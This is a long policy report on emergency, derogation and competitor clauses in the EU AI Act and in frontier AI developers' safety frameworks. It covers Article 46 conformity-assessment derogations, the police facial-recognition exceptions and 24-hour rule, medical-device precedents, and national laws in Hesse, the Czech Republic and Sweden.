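# Emergency and deviation clauses in AI laws and frontier developers' safety frameworks

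## What emergency and deviation clauses are, and how to tell when one has become routine

Emergency and deviation clauses let someone depart from a rule without breaking it. They appear in both statutes and companies' own policies. Most of those in AI rules exist in case a situation is too urgent for the normal procedure or a competitor does not follow similar rules.

Under the EU AI Act, police who want to run live facial recognition on a railway station's cameras to find an abducted child normally need approval first from a judge or an independent authority. If there is no time, they may start at once and ask for approval within 24 hours. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may not release its most dangerous models until it has adequate protections around them. It may lower those protections, on certain conditions, if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model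 without comparable protections.

Both provisions sound reasonable on first reading. Over time, either one could remain an exception or become a standing route. A standing route is a clause that people can use, or do use, so continuously that the rule it qualifies no longer binds in practice.

### Kinds of clause

A derogation is a permission, written into a law, to depart from one of its rules under stated conditions. Under Article 46 of the AI Act, for example, a national authority may, for exceptional reasons such as public security, let a company market an AI system for a sensitive use before the formal checks on it are complete.

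An exclusion places an activity entirely outside a law's scope, whether or not there is an emergency. For example, Article 2 of the AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

A waiver is a named official's decision to lift a requirement in a particular case. For example, the chief AI officer of a US federal agency can excuse an AI system from a required risk practice.

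An urgency clause lets someone act first and seek the required authorisation afterwards, as the police in the railway station do. A competitor clause, such as OpenAI's provision on rivals, makes the protections in a developer's own policy depend on what other developers do.

These labels can overlap. Article 46 is a derogation that contains an urgency clause, since police and civil protection authorities may in some cases start using a system and request authorisation during or after its use. The label still matters because, unlike an exclusion, a derogation or waiver requires somebody to make a decision each time, and others can count and contest those decisions.

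Whoever wrote a rule can also avoid it by amending it. The AI Act's requirements for sensitive uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the European Parliament and the Council, the EU's two legislative bodies, postponed most of those requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July. The legislators did not have to invoke an emergency, but the change took eight months of public procedure and came into force six days before the original deadline.

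A company can change its own rules with fewer formalities. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after a new model, Astra, came close to the highest level of hacking ability that the framework describes. OpenAI had said in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Even so, the same company wrote the rule, applies it and can change it just as it begins to restrict what the company does. If rewriting such a framework is easier than meeting the conditions of a clause in it, the company may never use the clause, and the fact that it went unused will prove very little.

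### The EU AI Act and developers' safety frameworks

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose. The European Commission, the EU's executive, counts nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places, such as live facial recognition. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on "nudification" apps and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, applies from 2 December 2026. The next category is high-risk systems, which include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps to examine visa requests. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider will have to manage its risks, document how it works, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment,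 in which the provider or an outside body checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to lighter disclosure duties, and most AI, such as spam filters, faces no new rules. Providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have separate obligations. The police in the railway station therefore depend on an exception to a ban, and then on a further exception to the condition attached to the first exception.

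A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the twelve that existed by December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards, such as misuse filters, limits on access and protection against theft. Eight of the twelve describe conditions under which the developer would halt development, and all twelve provide for their own revision.

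OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The thresholds concern harms on the scale of at least thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the High level makes an existing path to such harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open an unprecedented path, so the safeguards must be in place while OpenAI is still developing it. Astra was the first model that OpenAI classified as Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, explains that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes in many well-defended targets and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing the individual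 steps.

An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The framework doesn't require an outside body to agree. However, California now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and in May 2026 OpenAI issued a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet such duties. OpenAI (2026) explained that the older document remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

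### Why drafters include such clauses

Drafters cannot foresee every situation in which their rule will apply. The AI Act's legislators wanted prior approval for each police use of live facial recognition, but knew that a threat to life may leave no time to get it. Recital 35 of the Act limits urgent use without prior authorisation to situations that make such authorisation "effectively and objectively impossible".

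Without that route, officers would have to choose between obeying the law and finding the child, and some would break the law. A clause can attach conditions that wouldn't apply if officers simply broke the law. Officers who rely on urgency must keep the use to the absolute minimum and explain why they didn't ask a judge earlier. If the judge refuses, they have to stop at once and delete the data. So the clause can protect the public better in an emergency than an absolute rule that officers ignore.

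These clauses also have a political rationale, since governments and companies may reject rules without them. A government that expects to need facial recognition in a kidnapping may well vote against a ban with no exceptions, and a company that fears losing customers to a laxer rival may decline to publish a promise that holds whatever the rival does. If the alternative is no rule, a rule with an exception can be better. OpenAI also argues that once a rival's unprotected model is available, the danger in the world has already risen, and OpenAI's own safeguards can do less to reduce it.

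All these arguments have the same weakness, since they support a loose clause about as well as a tight one. The people who write rules can't foresee everything, but that is true whether the clause expires in a day or never. A good case for having some exception is therefore little help in judging a particular one, which depends largely on the details of its wording.

### Six questions to ask of a clause

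1. What is the trigger? This is the condition that must hold before anyone may use the clause. "Exceptional reasons of public security", one of the grounds in Article 46, calls for a good deal of judgement. A report of a missing child is much easier for an outsider to check.

2. Who decides that the condition holds? It may be a judge, a regulator, a minister, or the very person who wants to depart from the rule. Urgency clauses often split the job, with the police deciding at the start and a court deciding later.

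3. Does review come before or after? Prior review can prevent a harm. Later review can only stop it and repair some of the consequences. When an authority refuses an urgent request under Article 46, the police must discard everything the system produced, but nobody can undo a search in the street that followed from a false match.

4. When does the permission end? Some permissions run out on a date. Others last until an event occurs, as under Article 46, where the authorisation covers a limited period while the conformity assessment is under way. An ending of that sort is only as firm as the timetable for the event.

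5. Who learns of its use? An authority that grants a derogation under Article 46 must inform the Commission and the other member states, which then have 15 days to object. That gives governments a chance to intervene, though it is a different thing from telling the public. Timing and detail matter as well. A yearly total reveals how often police used a power and hides whether any single use was justified.

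6. What is the floor? The floor consists of the protections that remain in force even when someone uses the clause. For live facial recognition, one such protection is that no authority may take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person solely because of what the system produced, however urgent the case. A floor can also be relative. OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's, so this part of its floor depends partly on how low the rival has gone.

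Most of these questions don't apply to an exclusion, because it has no trigger, nobody grants it and it does not expire. The remaining question is what it covers, for instance when a system that soldiers and police share still counts as "exclusively" military.

### Signs of a standing route

The clearest sign that a clause has become routine is a trigger that is nearly always met. A flood or a kidnapping ends, but a "security threat" or "strong competition" can last for decades, and a clause that depends on either may be usable all that time. Competitor clauses are prone to this because they need only one rival with weaker rules. Three of the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* set no capability thresholds, and other developers had published no framework, so in most years at least one rival will probably have weaker rules. If the clause also requires that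 rival to have a comparably dangerous model, far fewer companies qualify, and whether the trigger is met depends heavily on how strictly the developer checks.

It is also a bad sign when the person who decides whether to invoke the clause benefits from invoking it, as when police want to find a suspect or a company wants to ship a product. Even people acting in good faith will tend to accept doubtful cases, because waiting is certain to hurt them now, while the harm from going ahead is uncertain and may fall on strangers. Review by someone with no stake in the outcome corrects for this, provided that the reviewer gets the facts and has the power to refuse.

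Without an end date, a permission continues until somebody takes the trouble to restore the rule, and after a year or two the people who remember why the exception began may have moved on. With an end date, whoever wants to keep the permission must ask again and give reasons, although this is weaker protection when renewal is a formality.

Another problem is use that outsiders cannot see. Secrecy is sometimes legitimate, since publishing the details of a police operation can wreck it. But without at least a count of uses and refusals, outsiders cannot tell whether the trigger limits use of the clause, or whether a temporary permission has become permanent.

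None of these signs is conclusive alone. The police in the railway station have a conflict of interest because they judge their own urgency, but they must put the case to someone else within a day. Heavy use can mean that there were many real emergencies. A clause may have no recorded use because its conditions are strict, because the rule's author preferred to amend the rule, or because nobody kept a tally. Where the rule has yet to take effect, as with the EU's requirements for high-risk systems, the wording is the only evidence available.

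## Using an AI system before its assessment is finished: Article 46 of the EU AI Act

Article 46 lets a national authority allow a high-risk AI system onto the market, or into use, before its conformity assessment is finished. In recital 130, which appears beside the article in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure*, the legislators reason that getting innovative technology quickly might be crucial for health, safety, the environment and society as a whole. That rationale is wider than emergencies, and the ordinary form of the derogation doesn't require urgency. It requires "exceptional reasons", which may concern public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. A flood would qualify, and a government could plausibly argue that a years-long campaign of sabotage against its power lines does too.

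### What the authority must find, and who can object

The permission also covers only a specific system in one country. Somebody must request it from the country's market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act there, and justify the request. The article does not specify whether this is the provider or the would-be user.

The hardest condition, in paragraph 3, is that the authority may grant the request only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The derogation therefore sets aside the procedure for proving compliance but keeps the requirements. The authority must quickly reach the same conclusion that the full assessment is meant to support. The strength of this safeguard depends on what evidence the authority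 requires, which the article does not specify.

Other duties also continue, because Article 46 allows a derogation only from Article 43, which sets out the assessment procedures. Under Article 27, a public body that uses a high-risk system must normally assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights and send the results to the authority. When Article 46 applies, the body may be excused from sending the results, but it must still do the assessment.

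The authorisation is temporary, but Article 46 sets no maximum duration and no rule on renewal. The only requirement on timing is that the conformity assessment be finished "without undue delay".

If neither the Commission nor another member state objects within 15 days, the authorisation counts as justified. If a government objects, or the Commission thinks the authorisation breaches EU law, the Commission consults the country and the companies involved and then decides. If it finds the authorisation unjustified, the national authority must withdraw it. Article 46 doesn't suspend the authorisation during this review or set a deadline for the Commission's decision, so a system needed for only two weeks will usually have served its purpose before the review ends. The authority doesn't have to report the requests it refuses, so other governments can count approvals but can't tell how many requests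 failed.

### Starting without authorisation

Paragraph 2 lets police and civil protection authorities use a system without requesting authorisation first, but on narrower grounds. The situation must be urgent for exceptional reasons of public security, or there must be a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. Danger to the environment or to a factory isn't enough unless it also meets one of these conditions.

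The agency must ask for authorisation during or after the use, again "without undue delay". The Act sets no fixed time limit for this request, whereas it allows 24 hours for live facial recognition. It also sets no deadline for the regulator's answer, and the agency may keep using the system while it waits, so a slow regulator prolongs the use of the system without authorisation.

The duty to stop using the system and discard all results after a refusal penalises detectives, who lose whatever they gained. It matters much less in an emergency control room, where the ambulances have already gone out. Discarding everything could even hurt the people the rule protects, since a caller whom the system wrongly ranked as low priority would want that ranking as evidence, and paragraph 2 has no exception for keeping a copy. Oddly, there is no matching duty to discard results when the Commission forces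 a withdrawal under paragraph 6.

### Which systems gain time

How much time Article 46 saves depends on the assessment the system would otherwise face. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps the routes under Article 43. In seven of the eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, including education, employment and law enforcement, the provider checks its own system without an outside body.

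Biometrics is the exception, because a provider may assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (the EU's agreed technical specifications) or common specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products.

High-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product. Paragraph 7 of Article 46 excludes these products from the article's derogation, so only any derogations in their own laws can apply.

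A provider that assesses itself does not have to wait for an outside assessor. It reviews its quality management, technical documentation and development process, and then declares that the system complies. If the system meets the requirements and the documents are in order, the provider can finish quickly without anybody's permission. If not, the authority can hardly conclude that the system complies. The ordinary derogation therefore saves such a provider little time, and may well slow it down, because it brings a regulator into a process that otherwise has none.

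Article 46 saves more time for biometric systems, especially while harmonised standards are late and the self-check is hard to use. It saves less of that time when police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, because the market surveillance authority then acts as the notified body. Much the same officials would be deciding whether to let the system start before they had finished assessing it.

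Under the urgency clause, by contrast, the agency can start using the system before the regulator has concluded anything. This can save months of compliance work, even for a system that its provider would have assessed alone. So the clause saves the most work when nobody outside the agency and its supplier has looked at the system.

### A call-ranking system in a flood

Suppose that a river floods a city on Monday 7 February 2028 and an emergency control room receives more calls than its staff can answer. A company has a system, not yet sold to anyone, that ranks calls by the apparent danger to life. Annex III includes systems that classify emergency calls, and the company may assess its system itself. It has written most of the documentation but hasn't finished testing how well the system works for callers with strong accents.

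On the ordinary route, the company sends its request that Monday. If the regulator takes a week and is satisfied, the system goes live on 14 February. If the other governments receive the notice the same day, they have until 29 February to object, and the water has probably gone down by then. But a system that misjudges callers with strong accents could fail the accuracy requirement, and the regulator would then have to refuse the request, even during the flood.

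On the urgent route, the control room switches the system on that Monday evening, asks for authorisation on Wednesday 9 February and gets an answer on 16 February. By then, the system has ranked callers for nine days without any outside check. If authorisation is granted, the objection period runs to 2 March. If it is refused, the control room stops using the system and deletes the rankings, but every decision already made to send or delay an ambulance stands.

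This route is available only if the control room belongs to a civil protection authority or the police. A private ambulance company with the same callers and queue might have to wait.

Suppose the regulator agrees, the flood ends on 20 February and the operators want to keep using the system. The authorisation must take account of the exceptional reasons behind it, but it doesn't automatically end when those reasons no longer apply. A careful regulator would set an end date. If the authorisation instead lasted "until the assessment is complete", the company would have an incentive to delay the assessment, limited only by its duty to avoid undue delay.

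### What the Digital Omnibus changed

If the same flood had come in February 2027, the control room would not have needed a derogation, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules. The delay covers the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them, and the duties of their providers and users. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

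The Omnibus neither amended nor postponed Article 46. The delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Prighter's *Article 46 Derogation from conformity assessment procedure* places the article in Section 5. The derogation has therefore been formally available since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the obligations it derogates from apply. If governments report no authorisations in 2026 or 2027, that would not show restraint on their part.

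Few derogations may be recorded for some time after that. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly. If the provider lawfully sold one unit before then, later units of the same type and model are treated the same way. If the company in the example had sold a single copy in November 2027, the control room could have bought another during the flood without asking for authorisation. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Until then, a low count of derogations may only mean that agencies are using older models.

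The Omnibus also gives the AI Office, a part of the Commission, sole supervision of many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. If the call-ranking company had built its own such model, it isn't obvious whether it should apply to the AI Office or to the national regulator, because Article 46 is written for an authority acting for the territory of one member state. This should be settled before an emergency occurs.

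### What happened with medical devices

EU law on medical devices offers the closest thing to a track record. Under Article 59 of the Medical Devices Regulation, as reproduced in Advisera's *Article 59*, a national authority may authorise a specific device that hasn't been through its conformity assessment if its use is in the interest of public health or of patients' safety or health. The trigger is looser than the AI Act's because it doesn't require exceptional reasons, and the authority doesn't have to find that the device meets all the substantive requirements. The authority must notify the Commission and the other countries unless the device is for a single patient. The Commission can also extend a national derogation to the whole EU, a power it doesn't have under Article 46, though its pandemic guidelines described this as a last resort (European Commission, 2020).

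The most detailed pandemic figures come from Britain, which has a similar power under its own regulations. The MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that it had issued 56 emergency authorisations between March and September 2020, compared with 3 in the same months of 2019. It received 131 applications in April and May 2020. It moved staff from other teams and aimed to consider each application within a week.

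The MHRA maintained that it never changed its criteria, and it rejected some applicants. Manufacturers had to report monthly on safety incidents and on where their products had gone, and to keep working towards normal certification. The power exists for situations like a pandemic, so the nearly nineteenfold rise in approvals is not alarming in itself, and what happened when the permissions ran out is a better test of how the power was used.

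British authorisations lasted at most six months unless the regulator, the MHRA, renewed them. The MHRA issued 17 for Covid testing, including one for an AI reader that interpreted rapid test results, and all 17 had expired or been cancelled by the time it gave evidence. Some lasted a long time. The MHRA extended the health department's authorisation for a repurposed rapid test, and the department's authorisation for its self-test did not expire until 30 June 2023.

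Germany gave shorter permissions. Its approvals for home Covid tests lasted about three months and could be renewed. PTA IN LOVE's *Laientests*, an article on a site for pharmacy assistants, reported about 30 pending applications in mid-February 2021. The federal device regulator, BfArM, approved three late that month, and a document from Lower Saxony's parliament, the Landtag Niedersachsen, gives a total of seven by 4 March. BfArM's *Verlängerungsbescheid* (2021), a renewal notice dated 15 June, extended one test's approval to 16 September.

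Pharmacists then had to work out whether they could still sell leftover tests after an approval lapsed, a question covered in PTA IN LOVE's *Sonderzulassung ausgelaufen*. The approvals governed the first placing of a test on the market, so their expiry clearly stopped new supplies, but the effect on boxes already on the shelf was less clear. The same confusion could arise under the AI Act, which also defines placing on the market as the first time a system becomes available. Article 46 contains no instructions for copies already installed when an authorisation ends. A regulator can avoid the problem by setting an end date for use as well as for sale.

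The pandemic permissions did end, at least in the British testing cases, but the regulator kept using the power behind them. Its public list was once MHRA's *Medical devices given exceptional use authorisations during the COVID-19 pandemic*. The current version is MHRA's *Medical devices given exceptional use authorisations*, and its stated purpose is now to keep devices in supply. MHRA's *List of medical devices that are no longer covered by an exceptional* (2025) includes products from one Dutch company whose authorisation ran from May 2024 to April 2025 and was then extended. The current list keeps expired entries for only two months, so it is hard for outsiders to work out how long each product relied on the exception.

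In early 2024 Estonia's health board asked its European counterparts how often they granted derogations, and 19 countries took part. The answers in Terviseamet's *EE Derogation survey results* (2024) add up to about 160 to 170 approvals a year from roughly 220 to 245 requests. These are officials' estimates, and practice varied a lot. One country approved all of its 10 to 15 yearly requests, while another rejected all four it received. The survey also suggests that authorities didn't ask for the whole technical file. If AI regulators do the same, they will check compliance less thoroughly than the wording of Article 46 suggests.

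About 70 per cent of requests succeeded, even though there was no pandemic that year. Several authorities asked applicants about expired certificates, remaining stock and progress with a notified body, which suggests that part of the demand came from existing products waiting for certification. The European Commission acknowledges in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) that there were very few notified bodies when the new device rules took effect. Legislators responded by repeatedly extending the transition periods, and some applicants told regulators that they no longer needed a derogation as a result.

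The derogation is in continuous use, but it is still an exception. The 170 approvals a year are very few compared with the estimate, cited in the Commission's proposal, of two million kinds of device on the world market. The AI Act has a similar shortage of standards and assessment bodies, and biometric companies may well be tempted to ask for derogations to get around it. Article 46 is harder to use this way than Article 59, because a queue at a notified body isn't in itself an exceptional reason of public security or public health.

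The legislative tracker BILL lists the Commission's proposed changes to the device rules, which would amend Article 59 and add an Article 59a for serious cross-border threats, disasters and crises. The UK Government expects the EU to adopt the proposal in the second quarter of 2027. Because Article 46 leaves AI medical devices to their own law, a hospital that wanted an unassessed AI system to read scans in the next pandemic would have to look for an exemption in the device rules.

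## Live facial recognition by police: the exceptions and the 24-hour rule in the EU AI Act

Article 46 of the AI Act postpones a check on a system, whereas Article 5 bans certain practices but still allows some live facial recognition. Article 5(1)(h), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, forbids law enforcement to use "real-time" remote biometric identification in places open to the public, except for three purposes.

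The prohibition on live facial recognition by police covers only its use, while the seven prohibitions listed before it also cover putting a system on the market. A company can therefore sell such a system to a police force, and the force can install it and leave it switched off, without breaching Article 5.

### What the ban covers

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers a system only if it meets every part of the definition. The system must identify people, which means finding out who they are by comparing a face, gait or other physical trait with a database. Unlocking a phone with your face is verification rather than identification, because the phone only checks you against your own record. The system must also be remote, meaning that it works without people's active involvement and usually at a distance.

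"Real-time" means the system captures and compares faces without significant delay. Police can't avoid the ban by adding a short artificial pause, but the Act doesn't specify how long a delay must be to count as significant. A publicly accessible space is any physical place that an undetermined number of people can enter, regardless of who owns it or whether entry requires a ticket. Airports and stadiums therefore qualify.

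Finally, the ban applies only when the police, or somebody acting on their behalf, use the system for law enforcement. It does not cover a shop that scans customers' faces on its own behalf to catch thieves, although the shop must comply with data protection law and with the Act's rules for high-risk systems once they apply.

### The three permitted purposes

Police may use such a system only where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

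1. A targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or a search for missing persons.
2. Preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to somebody's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is either present or foreseeable.
3. Locating or identifying somebody suspected of an offence in Annex II, in order to investigate, prosecute or carry out a sentence. The offence must carry a maximum prison term of at least four years in the country concerned.

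Annex II has 16 entries: terrorism; human trafficking; sexual exploitation of children; drug trafficking; arms trafficking; murder and grievous bodily injury; trade in human organs; trafficking in nuclear or radioactive materials; kidnapping and hostage-taking; crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court; hijacking of aircraft or ships; rape; environmental crime; organised or armed robbery; sabotage; and membership of a criminal organisation involved in any of the others. The legislators drew on the 32 offences in the law on the European arrest warrant.

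The four years refer to the longest sentence a court could impose, so an offence can qualify even if most offenders get much less. None of the 16 offences has a common European definition, according to Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), and Italy had not made the international crimes on the list punishable under its own law. Whether a search is legal could therefore depend on the country.

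Some of the purposes arise far more often than others. An imminent threat to life is rare and brief, but any large city always has people wanted for drug trafficking or armed robbery, so the condition for the third purpose is nearly always met. Whether police use stays exceptional therefore depends mostly on the procedure.

### From national law to annual report

Police may not use live facial recognition for any of the three purposes until their member state passes a law allowing it. That law must specify which purposes and offences it covers and set rules for requests, supervision and reporting. The government must send the law to the Commission within 30 days of its adoption. Irina Orssich of the EU's AI Office explains in Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions as ban on high-risk AI systems* that countries may set stricter rules than the Act but not looser ones.

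The police must then assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and register it in a non-public part of an EU database. In urgent cases they may start using the system before registering it, but the Act has no such exception for the assessment. The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 27, which governs the assessment, to December 2027. But Article 5 makes the assessment a condition of authorising live recognition, so the delay probably doesn't excuse the police from it.

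Police must then get authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. They must give reasons, and the authority must be satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate. It must also limit the use to the time, place and people strictly necessary. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted individual, which is simple for a missing child but harder for a terrorist threat with no known suspect. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Commission's guidelines exempt terrorist threats from the requirement to target a specific individual.

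When the system finds a match, two trained people must separately confirm it before anyone acts on it. This check comes from the Act's human oversight requirements, which are also postponed until December 2027. Until then, it rests largely on the Commission's guidelines. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that these guidelines are not binding.

The police must notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use. These authorities report annually to the Commission, which publishes totals without sensitive operational details. The reports must state how many authorisation requests were decided and with what results, so outsiders should eventually learn how often judges refuse. Article 5 doesn't expressly require a separate count of cases in which police started using the system without prior authorisation. Unless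 the Commission's reporting template includes one, outsiders may learn little from the reports about the urgency clause.

### What the 24-hour rule requires

Only recital 35 limits urgent use without prior authorisation to cases where getting that authorisation in time is impossible. Article 5 itself requires just a "duly justified situation of urgency". A recital guides courts in interpreting the law but isn't binding. The difference matters when a case is urgent but police could still reach a judge first, as may happen in a search for a missing teenager.

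The 24-hour rule limits how long police may wait before asking a court for authorisation. The Act sets no deadline for the court's answer and doesn't limit how long the cameras may run in the meantime. The court must decide whether the search is necessary and proportionate, but the Act doesn't specify what should happen if the search was justified but not urgent enough to start without authorisation. A court might approve the rest of the search and do nothing about the unauthorised hours.

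If authorisation is refused, police must delete the data the system captured and its results. They do not have to delete input they acquired lawfully under another law, according to recital 35 on the European Commission's website. This exception could cover ordinary security footage if police hold it on a separate legal basis.

### A refusal after 23 hours

Suppose that police are looking for an abducted girl and have a photograph of her.

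- **Saturday, 10:00.** They start live recognition at a railway station without authorisation.
- **11:30.** The system flags a girl on a platform. Two officers compare the pictures and agree, and a patrol stops the man with her. She turns out to be a different girl, travelling with her uncle, but the patrol searches his bag and finds stolen phones.
- **18:00.** The police send their request to the court, well within the limit.
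- **Sunday, 09:00.** The judge refuses, because nothing in the file connects the abduction to this station.

The police must switch the system off at once and delete the false match from the platform and the facial data of everyone who passed the cameras. They may keep the photograph of the missing girl and, if another law allows it, the station's ordinary recordings.

They can't undo the stop or the search, or make the officers forget what they saw. The system may have scanned 40,000 travellers by then, most of whom will never know. The Act doesn't settle what happens to the phones either. They are neither data nor an output of the system, so national rules of evidence decide whether a prosecutor may use them.

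If the match had been correct, the girl would still have been found. Her abductor's arrest would probably stand too, since the police would by then have evidence besides the match, though a defence lawyer might well challenge how they got it.

The police could also have waited until 09:59 on Sunday to ask for approval. If the judge had then taken two more days to decide, the cameras could have run for three days without it. Deletion would have removed more data, but many more people would have passed through the station.

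### Searching recorded footage

Police may still be able to use facial recognition in this case after the refusal, because Article 26(10) has looser rules for systems that search recordings afterwards. When police use one to look for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must ask for authorisation beforehand or, even without an emergency, within 48 hours. They need no authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect. If the police in the example had lawfully kept the station's recordings, they could search them on Monday for the man they suspect of the abduction.

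Verfassungsblog argues that facial recognition on recorded footage can be at least as intrusive as live recognition, because police have more footage and more time. Demonstrators may worry about being identified months later. A live search can lead to a stop within minutes, leaving little time to correct a mistake, which is a decent reason for stricter rules on live use. But it doesn't justify letting police request authorisation late when there is no emergency and the footage is already safely stored.

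The looser rules don't apply yet either, because the Digital Omnibus postponed Article 26 along with the other high-risk rules. Until December 2027, limits on such searches have to come from national law and the EU's data protection rules for police. Sweden has prepared a permit procedure for its police, security service and customs in Regeringskansliet's *Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering i efterhand* (2025), a government memorandum.

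### The laws in Hesse, the Czech Republic and Sweden

By December 2026, at least two countries and one German state had passed laws that allow live facial recognition under Article 5: the Czech Republic in *Zákon č. 230/2025 Sb* (Sbírka zákonů a mezinárodních smluv, 2025), Sweden in *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), and Hesse in *Gesetz zur Stärkung der Inneren Sicherheit in Hessen* (Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt für das Land Hessen, 2024).

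| | Hesse | Czech Republic | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 February 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 1 July 2026 |
| Where | Places where police may already film openly | International airports | Public places named in the permit |
| Whom police may seek | People who pose a terrorist threat or an immediate danger to life; certain victims; missing persons | Approved categories of wanted, missing or endangered people, and named individuals | One named person per permit |
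| Who approves | A judge | A senior judge of a High Court | A court for investigations and prosecutions, a prosecutor for prevention and enforcing sentences |
| Longest permit | No fixed number of days | 12 months, renewable repeatedly | One month |
| Decision after an urgent start | Police order lapses after three days unless a judge confirms it | Within 72 hours of a complete request | Promptly, with no fixed deadline |

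**Sweden** has the tightest rules on individual searches. Police may look for a missing person only if they suspect that the person is the victim of a crime, a condition that the AI Act doesn't impose. Even if an urgent search ends before a prosecutor or court has ruled on it, the police must report it for a decision on whether it was justified. If it wasn't, they delete the data. People whom police identify or locate in a criminal investigation must normally be told, although secrecy can delay or prevent this. A companion regulation, *Förordning om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), requires police to notify the privacy authority of every use.

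The prosecutor's role is a weakness because prosecutors work with the police and are less independent of them than judges are. Political pressure for the law was also strong. In the three years before the vote, gangland shootings killed 23 bystanders and wounded 30, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*.

**Hesse** brought its police power to use live facial recognition into force on the day the EU ban began to apply. Frankfurt police have used the technology in the district around the main station since July 2025. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties organisation, is supporting a lawsuit by board members of an advice centre for sex workers, whose visitors pass the cameras. The statement of claim, *Klagebegründung an das Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt am Main* (Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, 2026), objects that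 officers decide for themselves how similar two faces must be to count as a match, and that the urgency power doesn't meet the AI Act's requirements. Hesse allows urgent use where there is "danger in delay", a familiar standard in German police law that doesn't obviously require prior authorisation to be impossible to obtain. The Greens in the state parliament had already challenged the provisions before Hesse's constitutional court in *Normenkontrollantrag* (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen im Hessischen Landtag, 2025).

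Police in the **Czech Republic** had used facial recognition at Prague's Václav Havel Airport since 2018, according to *Czech police forced to turn off facial recognition cameras at the Prague*, an article by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. epravo.cz's *Výroční zpráva ÚOOÚ za rok 2025* reports that the Czech data protection authority found no explicit legal basis for the system. Police switched it off on 1 August 2025. EDRi considers its use in the preceding six months illegal because the AI Act's ban already applied and no court had approved the system.

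In December 2025 the system's operator asked the High Court in Prague for permission to restart it, and the court agreed. danovky.cz's *Face recognition at airports gets green light from High Court* calls this the first practical application of Article 5, though Frankfurt's system had already been running for months. The court reasoned that an airport attracts crime, that ordinary cameras and border checks can't identify people as quickly, and that staff would review every match. It also gave weight to the fact that the system covers busy points but not shops or rest areas. By May 2026 the system was back in use, according to EDRi's *A push back to Czech football club‘s plan to install facial recognition* (2026).

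The Czech permit covers categories of people, and police can add individuals to these categories without asking the judge again. They must notify a designated overseer within 24 hours, and the overseer can have a person removed from the database. The system keeps biometric data from the images for 90 days, although the government had earlier agreed to cut this to 30 days for people the system didn't recognise, as Reclaim Your Face's *Biometric surveillance in the Czech Republic* reported. Only the applicant takes part in the proceedings, and nobody can appeal.

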